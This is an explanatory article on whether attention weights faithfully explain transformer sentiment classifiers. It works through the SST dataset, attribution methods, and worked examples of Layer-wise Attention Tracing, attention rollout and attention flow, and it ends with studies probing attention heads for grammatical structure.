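# Attention weights as explanations in transformer sentiment models

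## How attention works in a sentiment model, and what an explanation must show

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the attitude they express, in the simplest case into positive and negative. Many sentiment classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process all the words of a text in parallel and mix information between them over several layers. Attention weights control the mixing. When a layer updates one word position, each weight sets the share, between 0 and 1, that another position contributes. The weights are easy to extract and to display as shading over the text, so researchers have often presented them as showing which words mattered for a prediction. Researchers have disputed the accuracy of this explanation since at least 2019.

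### A one-line review and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Most people would read the review *It's definitely not dull* as mild praise, although *dull* is a complaint and *not* is, if anything, negative. The favourable reading comes from the two words together. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues used this sentence to test negation in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). Their network, which builds up a sentence's meaning along its grammatical tree, labelled it neutral and labelled *It's just incredibly dull* negative. They counted the shift from negative to neutral as a success, since denying that a film is bad does not amount to calling it good.

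The same paper introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a standard dataset for this kind of work. It holds 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. A parser, a program that finds grammatical structure, split them into 215,154 distinct phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The slider had 25 positions, but most raters settled on one of five. The five-class version, SST-5, therefore has the labels very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive, with 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing. The two-class version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, which leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for testing.

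Since the raters also judged single words and short phrases, SST records how sentiment arises inside a sentence. Most short phrases were neutral, and strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones. This is hard to show in any explanation that gives each word a single score.

The five-class task is also hard. The 2013 network classified 85.4% of whole sentences correctly in the two-class form and only 45.7% in the five-class form. In *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) reached 47.5% on SST-5 with the small transformer they used to develop their method for tracing attention. An explanation of such a model has to account for about as many wrong answers as right ones.

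### From words to attention weights

A transformer starts from tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The example has six: *It*, *'s*, *definitely*, *not*, *dull* and the full stop. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (300 numbers in Wu and colleagues' model). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original design, built for translation. That design adds a second list of numbers to each embedding to mark the token's place in the sentence, because nothing else in the network registers word order.

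Each attention layer then multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices. The products are a query, a key and a value. The names come from looking things up: the query resembles a search term, the key resembles the label on a file, and the value is the content of the file. With the queries of all positions stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the value vectors as the rows of V, the layer computes

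$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of positions, high where a query and a key point in similar directions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and these shares are the attention weights. Division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their product would have variance d, and with large scores the softmax would give nearly everything to one position and leave almost no gradient for training.

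Suppose, for example, that the scaled scores for the query at *dull* are 0 for *It*, *'s* and the full stop, 1 for *definitely*, and 2 for both *not* and *dull* itself. The softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.05 for each of the first three, 0.13 for *definitely*, and 0.36 each for *not* and *dull*. The attention output at the position of *dull* is then 0.36 times the value vector of *not*, plus 0.36 times that of *dull*, plus small amounts of the others. A chart would still label this position *dull*, even though its content now comes partly from *not*.

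A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, and therefore its own attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of 64 dimensions, joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one more matrix. They stacked six such layers in the encoder, the half of their network that processes the input text, and Wu and colleagues kept the same numbers for sentiment. Six layers of eight heads produce 48 tables of weights. For a six-token review, each table has 36 entries, which makes 1,728 weights in total, too many to take in at a glance.

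Each layer has two other components whose effects the attention weights do not record. The first is a feed-forward part, a small network that comes after the attention heads and transforms the vector at each position separately. The second is the residual connection around both the attention part and the feed-forward part. It adds each part's input to its output, so a position keeps its earlier content alongside whatever it has taken in. Layer normalisation then rescales the result of each addition.

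Wu and colleagues add one more attention computation after the top layer. It gives each position in that layer a single weight and computes the weighted sum, which a small classifier uses to predict the label. Other studies start from BERT, a transformer already trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of text. They add a classification layer and continue training on sentiment data.

### From one attention layer to a stack

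Attention is older than the transformer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added it to a recurrent network, which processes words one at a time and carries a state forward. For each French word it produced, their system computed a weight for every position in the English source. They plotted the weights as a grid and found that the larger weights mostly matched words with their translations, even where the word order differed. For example, French puts *zone* first when translating *European Economic Area*, and the weight for *zone* fell on *Area*. They interpreted the grid as showing which source positions mattered more in producing each word.

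Text classifiers soon took over the device in a simpler form. In the typical design, which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe, a recurrent network runs over the sentence in both directions and leaves a state vector h at each of T positions. One attention layer on top gives each state a weight α, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\left(\theta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t\right)$$

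Here θ stands for the learned parameters of the output layer and σ for the function that turns its result into a probability. The model has a single row of attention weights, one per word, right before the output, so people understandably took those weights as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace print a hostile film review that the model gives a 0.01 probability of being positive, with heavy shading on *waste* in a phrase about wasted time. They reject the inference that *waste* produced the verdict, though they call it tempting, because other weights could have led to the same output.

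Researchers still commonly treated attention weights as a measure of importance. Jain and Wallace illustrate the prevailing view with a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, who wrote that attention provides "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Vaswani and colleagues suggested that their design might also make models more interpretable. As late as 2022, Brauwers and Frasincar's *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* described each weight as a direct indication of how important its vector is. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) attribute the appeal to attention's explicit token-to-token maps, which resemble human reading patterns, whereas the states of a recurrent network are opaque.

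This reading is already weak in the recurrent model. The weight at *dull* applies to the state vector at that position, which summarises the whole sentence with an emphasis on the neighbouring words. Bastings and Filippova (2020) make the general point in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention shows how much weight each representation receives at one stage of the computation, and that by then the representation may contain information from other words.

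Transformers are designed so that each position absorbs information from other positions at every layer. A recurrent network needs five steps to carry information from the first token of the example to the last, but a transformer needs only one layer because each position can draw on all positions of the layer below. The weights apply to positions that each stand for a single word only in the first layer. If the full stop attends to *dull* with a weight of 0.7 in the first layer, and another position attends to the full stop with a weight of 0.8 in the second, a chart of the second layer would mark the full stop as the word that matters, though much of what its position now holds came from *dull*. After a few more layers, every position may contain something of all six tokens. The residual connections preserve part of each token's own content, so the labels on a high-layer chart still have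 some meaning, but the chart does not show how much of the original word is left. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the weights of all layers into one score per input word, including Layer-wise Attention Tracing, attention rollout and attention flow.

### Other ways of scoring words

An attribution method is any procedure that scores each input word by its importance to a prediction. Four such methods are repeatedly compared with attention as ways to explain predictions. In the formulas below, f_c(x) is the model's output for class c, for instance "positive", and x_i is the embedding of word i.

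Gradient sensitivity measures how fast the output changes when the embedding of a word changes slightly:

$$S_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert$$

The derivative is a vector with one component for each number in the embedding. The bars denote the vector's length, which gives a single positive score. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) uses this version. The 2020 tracing paper squares the derivatives instead.

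Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the embedding itself:

$$G_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Bastings and Filippova give this form, in which the score has a sign, so a word can count for or against a class. Wu and Ong multiply component by component and then take the length of the result, which discards the sign. Two papers that both report "gradient × input" may therefore use different measures.

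Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i^{(l)}=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j^{(l+1)}$$

Here a_i is the activation of unit i in layer l, w_ij is the strength of its connection to unit j in the layer above, and z_j is the total input of unit j. If a unit with relevance 2 receives an input of 3 from one source and 1 from another, the first source gets relevance 1.5 and the second gets 0.5. The rule is meant to keep total relevance constant from layer to layer, down to the words. Attention and residual connections do not fit the formula directly, so Wu and Ong use a linear approximation around zero for them. They also ignore the derivatives of the activation functions, and they leave open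 how much this harms the results in BERT, where the activation function does not always increase.

Leave-one-out is the simplest of the four. It blanks a word and records the change in the output:

$$L_i=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\,x_i=0})$$

The second term is the output with the embedding of word i set to zero. A common variant removes the word instead. A sentence of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, whereas the gradient methods need one forward and one backward pass.

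These scores are easiest to compare in a toy model that has no attention and adds up one number per word, f(x) = Σ w·x_i, where w is a fixed vector. Gradient × input, LRP and leave-one-out all give word i the score w·x_i, which is what it contributed to the output. Gradient sensitivity gives every word the same score, the length of w, because a small change in any word affects the output equally. Bastings and Filippova therefore use "saliency" for the effect a word has on the output and "sensitivity" for how much the output changes when the word is changed slightly.

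The methods stop agreeing once words interact. Blanking *not* in the example leaves *It's definitely dull*, an ordinary negative review, so the output of a model that handles negation should change a lot. Blanking *dull* leaves *It's definitely not*, a fragment unlike anything in the training data, and a change in the output may reflect the oddness of the input more than the importance of the word. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, add that leave-one-out treats words as independent of each other. Gradients can shrink towards zero where the model's output has levelled off, even if the word was decisive. All four methods predate current language models, though researchers have since adapted gradient-based attribution to models that generate text token by token, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports.

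### Plausibility and faithfulness

If attention and a gradient score disagree about a sentence, deciding which is wrong requires a standard for explanations. The most widely used standard separates plausibility from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

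Suppose a classifier has learned from its training reviews that *definitely* goes with praise, and labels *It's definitely not dull* positive for this reason alone. An explanation that highlights *not dull* would be plausible, since nearly everyone would accept it, but unfaithful, because those words didn't determine the label. Highlighting *definitely* would be faithful, even though it would seem implausible and look like a malfunction. A developer needs the faithful explanation because it shows that the classifier would also label *definitely dull* positive.

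Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme case, an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, but people who use the system make better decisions because they soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject human-made correct answers as a test, because these reflect what a model ought to do, and an explanation must cover the model's mistakes too. Agreement between attention weights and an emotion dictionary, or words that people have underlined, is therefore evidence of plausibility, which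 may still be useful, but it does not show whether the weights are a faithful explanation.

The evidence needed to show faithfulness is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only three assumptions that existing tests rely on. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third, the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Word-deletion tests depend on this third assumption, and so does any shaded text offered as an explanation.

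The paper does not endorse these assumptions, and it suggests that a determined critic can find a counter-example to any method. It proposes asking how faithful a method is, for which task and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. Movie-review sentiment is one of its examples of a task where a method might be faithful enough even if it fails elsewhere. The linearity assumption is nonetheless hard to defend even for a review as short as *It's definitely not dull*, because the effect of *not* depends on the word that follows.

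## How attention is traced down to the input words

Only the lowest layer's attention weights apply directly to individual words, so tracing methods combine the weights of all layers into one score per input word. Layer-wise Attention Tracing (LAT), which Wu and colleagues developed for sentiment models in 2020, starts with a fixed quantity of attention at the top of the network and passes it down through the layers to the words, dividing it in proportion to the weights. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two alternatives in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Attention rollout also passes shares downwards but accounts for the residual connections. Attention flow treats the weights as limits on how much attention could pass. All three methods use only the attention weights, so they are easy to apply to any transformer but leave out much of what the network computes.

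### LAT and the encoder behind it

Wu and colleagues developed LAT on the original transformer's encoder, with its six layers of eight heads. In layer l, head h computes a new vector at position j as a weighted sum of value vectors:

$$z_{h(j)}^{l}=\sum_{i}\alpha_{h(i\to j)}^{l}\,v_{h(i)}^{l}$$

Here v is the value vector at position i, and α with the subscript h(i→j) is the attention weight that position j gives to position i. The arrow shows that content moves from i to j. The rest of the layer turns the joined results of all eight heads into the input of the next layer.

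Wu and colleagues call the extra attention computation above the sixth layer a local attention layer. Its weights αᶜ add up to 1, and the classifier works only from the weighted sum c of the top-layer vectors x:

$$c=\sum_{i}\alpha_{i}^{c}\,x_{i}^{L+1}$$

L is the number of layers, and L+1 marks the output of the top one.

LAT retraces this computation in the opposite direction. It starts with a quantity Aᶜ, normally set to 1, and gives every head at position i an amount in proportion to the local attention weight there:

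$$A_{h(i)}^{L+1}=\alpha_{i}^{c}\,A^{c}$$

The second step takes the attention through one layer. On the forward pass, position j drew a share α of its content from position i, so LAT hands the same share of whatever attention j holds back to i. Since i may have supplied content to many positions, it collects from all of them:

$$A_{h(i)}^{l}=\sum_{j}\alpha_{h(i\to j)}^{l}\,A_{h(j)}^{l+1}$$

The forward formula sums over the positions that supply content, and the tracing formula sums over the positions that draw on it. LAT applies the tracing formula once per layer, from the top layer to the first, and then adds up what the heads have delivered to each word:

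$$A_{i}^{x}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_{h(i)}^{1}$$

Each position's attention weights over the layer below add up to 1, so within one head the total attention stays the same at every layer down to the input words.

### A worked example

For example, a model with one head and two layers receives the input *a bad film*. The local attention weights are 0.2 at the position of *a*, 0.5 at *bad* and 0.3 at *film*. In the following weights for the two layers, each row shows how much one position attends to *a*, *bad* and *film*, in that order.

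| Attending position | Upper layer | Lower layer |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| *bad* | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| *film* | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |

The top positions start with 0.2 for *a*, 0.5 for *bad* and 0.3 for *film*, which add up to 1. Through the upper layer, *bad* receives 0.2 × 0.4 from *a*, 0.5 × 0.8 from itself and 0.3 × 0.5 from *film*, for a total of 0.63. The same sum over the other two columns gives 0.21 for *a* and 0.16 for *film*. The lower layer starts from these three totals, so *bad* receives 0.21 × 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.537. The final scores are 0.268 for *a*, 0.537 for *bad* and 0.195 for *film*.

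The local weights alone would rank *film* above *a*. The trace reverses the order because both layers pass much of the weight at the *film* position to *bad*.

### Attention rollout

Rollout starts from the residual connection, which LAT leaves out. If V holds the vectors of all positions and W is a layer's attention matrix, with the attending positions as rows, then the layer adds the attention output to what was already there:

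$$V_{l+1}=V_{l}+WV_{l}=(W+I)\,V_{l}$$

The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stands for each position keeping its own content. The rows of W + I add up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the sum to make them shares again:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout averages the attention matrix W over the heads in each layer and adjusts the result for residual connections. It then multiplies the adjusted matrices of all layers together, with the lowest layer on the right. Each entry of the product measures how much one top-layer position draws on one input word. The entry is the sum of the values of all paths between them, where a path's value is the product of the weights along it.

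For *a bad film*, the upper layer's row for *bad* becomes (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) instead of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). After the local weights and the upper layer are applied, the weights on the three positions are (0.205, 0.565, 0.230). After the lower layer, the scores are 0.232 for *a*, 0.552 for *bad* and 0.216 for *film*. The score for *film* is now closer to the score for *a* because half of each position's weight passes directly to the same position in the layer below.

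Multiplying out the two adjusted matrices gives four routes for attention, which can pass through the weights in both layers, in neither, in only the upper layer or in only the lower one. Rollout gives each route a quarter of the total, while LAT follows only the route that uses the weights in both layers. A six-layer model has 64 routes, so for a single head the path that LAT traces makes up one sixty-fourth of the rollout score.

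The equal split is also an assumption. The derivation leaves out the heads' value and output matrices and gives the attention output the same weight as the content already at each position. A trained network may weight them differently. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, points out that DINOv2, an image transformer, learns multipliers for its attention and feed-forward branches, so the effective share of the residual connection is not exactly one half.

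### Attention flow

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. No link can carry more than its capacity, and every position between the start and the end must pass on exactly as much as it receives. An input word's score is the largest flow that could run from the chosen upper position to that word, calculated separately for each word. Along a single path, the narrowest link limits the flow, whereas rollout would multiply the weights. Paths that share a link also share its capacity, so their combined flow can be less than the sum of their separate limits.

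The example's trace starts from a local attention layer, so the three local weights must also serve as capacities. At most 1.0 can then leave the top, and all of it can reach *bad*. The 0.2 and 0.5 from the top positions of *a* and *bad* can flow through the middle position of *bad*, whose link to the word *bad* can carry 0.8. The 0.3 from the top position of *film* can flow through the middle position of *film*, whose link to *bad* can carry 0.3. The maximum flow to *a* is 0.50 and to *film* 0.55, so flow ranks these two words in the opposite order from LAT and rollout.

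| | LAT | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | absent | half of each layer | half of each layer |
| Heads | separate traces, then a sum | average in each layer | average in each layer |
| Value of one path | product of its weights | product of its weights | smallest capacity on it |
| *a*, *bad*, *film* | 0.268, 0.537, 0.195 | 0.232, 0.552, 0.216 | 0.50, 1.00, 0.55 |
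| Cost | as rollout, once per head | O(dn²) | O(d²n⁴) |

Abnar and Zuidema say that computation grows as dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow, where d is now the number of layers and n is the number of tokens. The rollout figure applies to tracing from one top position, which multiplies a single row by each layer's matrix; tracing from every top position takes about n times as long. The flow figure is the square of the number of links. With six layers and a sentence of 19 tokens, the average in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, dn² is about 2,200 and d²n⁴ is about 4.7 million. With 500 tokens, they are 1.5 million and 2.25 trillion. These numbers show how computation grows and are not running times, but they explain why Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, dismissed flow as unfeasible to compute. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*,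 suggest shrinking the network by skipping or merging layers, or by grouping tokens, at some loss of accuracy.

Rollout treats a weight as the exact proportion of a word's identity that moves up, while flow calculates the most that could move. A rollout score can therefore never exceed the flow score for the same word and starting point. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout concentrated on fewer words, while flow spread its scores across the most-attended words. They preferred flow on balance because its scores agreed better with those from blanking out words, and they suspected that rollout's strictness adds little when the underlying assumptions are so rough.

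Flow scores are calculated separately for each word, so they do not divide up a common total. In the example they add up to 2.05, although only 1.0 can leave the top of the network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2021 that flow scores are nonetheless Shapley values, which are shares of a joint payoff under a standard rule from game theory. Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along, so what one token adds depends on which others are already present. They restore the Shapley property by defining the payoff as the sum of the maximum flows calculated separately for each word, but they concede that this makes the result trivial. In the example that payoff would be 2.05, which is more than the network could carry at one time.

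Running one flow to all the words at once avoids the double counting, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that such a problem often has many solutions, each dividing the flow differently among the words. In *a bad film*, the rollout scores are one maximum flow and sending everything to *bad* is another, since each sends the full 1.0 down. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that keeps the flow away from its limits, which singles out one solution, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

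### LAT's assumptions against its own equations

Wu and colleagues say that LAT leaves out the feed-forward parts and the residual connections because they wanted to study attention and not the activations it acts on. Leaving out the feed-forward parts is easier to justify, because they work on each position separately and so move nothing between positions, although they can still amplify or cancel what has arrived from a particular word. The residual connection carries content from each position to the same position in the next layer. In *a bad film*, the vector for *bad* in the second layer contains the original embedding of *bad* whatever the first layer's attention weights are, and LAT does not count this contribution. Abnar and Zuidema's rollout and flow also leave out the feed-forward parts but include the residual term, so Wu and colleagues are only partly right that Abnar and Zuidema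 made the same assumptions.

LAT's treatment of heads conflicts more directly with how the network works. The tracing formula passes attention from head h in one layer only to head h in the layer below. But in the forward equations, each layer joins the outputs of all eight heads and transforms them together, and every head in the next layer computes its values from the result. Over six layers, content can travel through 8⁶, or 262,144, sequences of heads, and LAT follows only the eight that keep the same head number in every layer.

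Head numbers are arbitrary because swapping two heads in a layer, along with the parameters that receive their outputs, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But the swap can change the LAT scores completely. Suppose a two-layer model with two heads per layer reads a two-word input. In the upper layer, head 1 attends only to the first position and head 2 only to the second. In the lower layer, every position attends to itself in head 1 and to the other position in head 2. LAT traces head 1 to the first position and then to the first word. It traces head 2 to the second position and then also to the first word, so the first word receives the entire score. If the two lower heads swap numbers, the second word receives it instead. LAT therefore fails a requirement that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists as standard for attribution methods, that models computing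 the same function should get the same scores.

Averaging the heads of each layer, as rollout does, removes the dependence on numbering. Abnar and Zuidema warn against tracing heads separately because of this dependence. To study a particular head, they apply its weights in its own layer and combine all the heads in the layers below. Metzger and colleagues give the same warning but also report useful results from tracing heads separately, which they attribute to heads tending to keep their tasks from layer to layer. LAT's shortcut may do little damage where that tendency is strong, but its strength depends on the trained model, and nothing in the architecture enforces it.

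Wu and colleagues describe Aᶜ as divided among the heads, but their equation for the starting quantity multiplies it only by the position's local weight and gives every head the full result. Each head therefore starts with a total of 1 and passes a total of 1 to the words, so with eight heads the scores add up to 8.

Dividing the scores by 8 would turn them back into shares of the starting quantity. Wu and colleagues instead apply a softmax, which also makes the scores add up to 1 but changes their proportions. If eight heads all had the weights of the *a bad film* example, the softmax would turn scores of 2.144, 4.296 and 1.560 into 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. With a single head, it would give 0.31, 0.40 and 0.29. The underlying share of *bad* is 0.537 in both cases.

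The softmax doesn't change how words rank by score within a sentence, but it makes comparisons between sentences less reliable. The scores in every sentence add up to 8 before the softmax, so words in a long sentence have smaller scores on average, and the softmax turns the small differences between them into nearly equal shares. A word with twice the average score gets 7.4 times the share of an average word in a sentence of four tokens, but only 1.2 times in a sentence of 40. Wu and colleagues averaged each word's scores over all the sentences in which it occurs before relating them to ratings of emotional meaning, so short sentences may have had an outsized influence on those averages.

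### No trace depends on the predicted class

Swapping the *positive* and *negative* outputs of the classifier on top of the encoder would reverse every prediction but leave the attention weights, and therefore the LAT, rollout and flow scores, unchanged. For *a bad film*, the trace gives *bad* the highest score whether the model predicts *very negative* or *very positive*. A high score also doesn't indicate whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

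Attribution methods, as usually defined, start from the model's output. Sarpong and Commey define them for the score of one target class, and ask which quantity a method passes back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes back the output score of a class, while LAT passes back an arbitrary 1. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that rollout tends to emphasise irrelevant tokens because it doesn't take the class into account. Whether a method depends on the class matters most when a model is often wrong, as on the five-class task where Wu and colleagues' classifier was right less than half the time. If two reviews produce the same attention weights up to the last layer but the classifier gets only one of them right, tracing the attention can't help explain the mistake.

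Later methods use gradients to make the scores class-specific, so the scores no longer trace attention alone. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, for instance, offer versions of attention flow in which a link's capacity depends on the derivative of the output with respect to the attention weight, either alone or multiplied by the weight.

### How rollout changes with depth

Each layer of rollout replaces a position's row by a mixture of rows from the layer below, and repeated mixing makes things alike. In a deep enough model, all the top positions may trace back to nearly the same distribution over the input words. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix R:

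$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_{j}\lvert R_{ij}-R_{kj}\rvert$$

The coefficient is 1 when two rows put weight on no words in common, and 0 when all rows are identical. In the two-layer rollout of *a bad film*, the two rows that differ most are the row for the top position of *a*, (0.6225, 0.2875, 0.0900), and the row for *bad*, (0.1325, 0.7425, 0.1250). They give a coefficient of 0.49.

The experiments used transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token for each measurement. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.012 with seven and 0.0000015 with twenty. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models explained about 69% of the variance in age with either three or twenty layers. A model can therefore predict well even when its rollout rows are nearly identical, partly because rollout omits value vectors, normalisation and feed-forward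 parts and so does not describe the hidden states.

In a sentiment model with a local attention layer, a very small coefficient would make the local weights almost irrelevant to the trace. Each input word would get nearly the same score whether the layer favoured the position of *bad* or that of *film*. The common distribution may still be uneven. In the age models, its sum of absolute differences from uniform was about 0.13 to 0.16 after training, compared with 0.018 in models with random parameters. Biccari and colleagues interpret this as a difference between trained and untrained models, but do not claim that the top-ranked measurements drive the predictions. The six highest-ranked measurements often overlapped with those from a gradient-based method, but the two rankings were almost uncorrelated over all 72.

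The mathematics puts a ceiling on the coefficient. If κ(A⁽ˡ⁾) is the coefficient of the attention matrix in layer l, before the identity term comes in, then

$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(A^{(l)})}{2}$$

In the example, the two attention matrices have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, a little above the actual 0.49. If the attention matrices keep coefficients close to 1 as layers are added, the product can stay large, so the decline in the age models is an empirical result that the ceiling does not guarantee. The identity term also slows the mixing, because with n tokens it keeps the coefficient of every rollout layer at or above (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is close to one half for sentences of ordinary length.

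Rola worked out the condition under which the ceiling for a single layer is exact. Among the pairs of tokens whose rows differ most, there must be at least one in which each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. On real inputs to the BERT-family models RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the condition held for essentially every input at every layer when Rola tested only words. It failed more often when the test included the classification and separator tokens, since these can attract more attention from others than they give to themselves. In uniformly random matrices it held only 24–30% of the time. Better estimates for single layers would therefore not improve the ceiling for words in these models. Any remaining gap arises when the layers are multiplied together, and it can be large, so one can infer little from a high ceiling about how far a particular rollout has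 converged.

LAT has no identity term to slow the mixing. In *a bad film*, multiplying the two attention matrices without that term gives a coefficient of 0.16, about a third of rollout's 0.49. If each of six layers had a coefficient of 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.016 for LAT's product and 0.18 for rollout's. Single heads can have sharper weights than an average of eight, which would keep LAT's coefficient higher. Even so, LAT follows a path through a kind of network known to lose distinctions quickly. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reviews a proof by Dong and colleagues that, in a stack of attention layers with no residual connections or feed-forward parts, the differences between positions shrink doubly exponentially with depth. In real transformers, residual connections and feed-forward parts counteract this loss.

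### Models that attend only to earlier words

The encoders in this section let every position attend to every other. Models that generate text, such as the GPT series, mask later tokens, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. People also use such models to classify sentiment, but a trace through one is biased toward the first token, regardless of meaning. That token can attend only to itself, so any attention that reaches it in an upper layer stays on it through every lower layer.

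An example with three tokens and two layers shows how a trace drifts towards the first token. Suppose each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first position puts all its attention on itself, the second puts half on each of two tokens, and the third puts a third on each of three. A trace from the third position, without the residual term, gives the first token 0.61, the second 0.28 and the third 0.11, even though no position weights one available token above another. The residual term delays this drift but does not prevent it in a deep model.

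Abnar and Zuidema anticipated this and recommended normalising by the receptive field, the set of tokens that a position can attend to, but gave no formula. For rollout, one option is to divide each word's score by the score it would get if all the weights were even, as in the three-token case.

Metzger and colleagues require that, if all capacities in the network are equal, every earlier token's flow score should equal that shared capacity, regardless of the token's position. Their correction, as printed, does not achieve this. For a sequence of O tokens, they divide the flow from token m towards the prediction of token n by 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m. This simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every earlier token and so cannot change their order. They also describe the bias as favouring later tokens, whereas Abnar and Zuidema expected it to favour the first ones. Counting paths supports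 Abnar and Zuidema. With equal capacities and at least two layers, token m has n − m separate routes to the position that predicts token n, so earlier tokens get larger flows. Dividing by n − m would satisfy the condition.

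## What inspecting attention heads shows about grammar and meaning

Wu and colleagues developed LAT in response to studies that had found grammatical structure in attention weights. They reasoned that if attention reflects how the words of a sentence fit together, it might also reflect what the words mean. Most of those earlier studies compared the weights of each attention head in a trained model with a grammatical analysis of the input sentences.

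The analysis is usually a dependency tree, in which every word except the root depends on another word, its governor. In *a bad film*, both *a* and *bad* depend on *film*. Researchers often report the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which a method picks the correct governor.

### Trees from translation encoders

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained transformers to translate English into seven languages, using 0.2 million to 51 million sentence pairs per language. Every encoder had six layers of eight heads. For each head, they treated the attention weights as the strengths of links between words and used an algorithm to pick the tree with the largest total weight. They supplied the correct root, which the weights do not identify, and scored the trees on 1,000 sentences from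 news and Wikipedia.

The best head, in the English–Chinese model, scored 38.87, compared with 10.1 for random weights and 88.22 for a state-of-the-art trained parser. A right-branching tree, which just chains neighbouring words together, scored 35.08, so most of the head's lead over random weights could come from linking neighbours. Only 16 of the 336 heads in the seven models beat the right-branching tree, 15 of them by a point or less. No head in the English–Turkish model, which had the least training data, beat it. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that the higher-scoring trees linked each word to the next. English grammar often connects neighbours, so a head that always attends to the next word gets about a third of the links right regardless of the sentence's meaning.

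### Dependency alignment in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, skipped the trees and measured how much attention runs between grammatically related words. They used the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Their dependency alignment score for a head is

$$\text{DepAl}=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}(x)\,\text{dep}(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

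where α is the attention weight that token i gives to token j in sentence x, and dep is 1 if the two tokens are in a dependency relation and 0 otherwise. They left out attention to the first token of each sentence, an attention sink that took 57% of the total on average.

Attention aligned most closely with dependency relations in the third to fifth layers. Attention in these layers also spanned the shortest distances, and across all heads alignment fell as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.73. Adjacent tokens in the sample had a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, compared with 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. A layer can therefore show high alignment simply by attending to nearby words.

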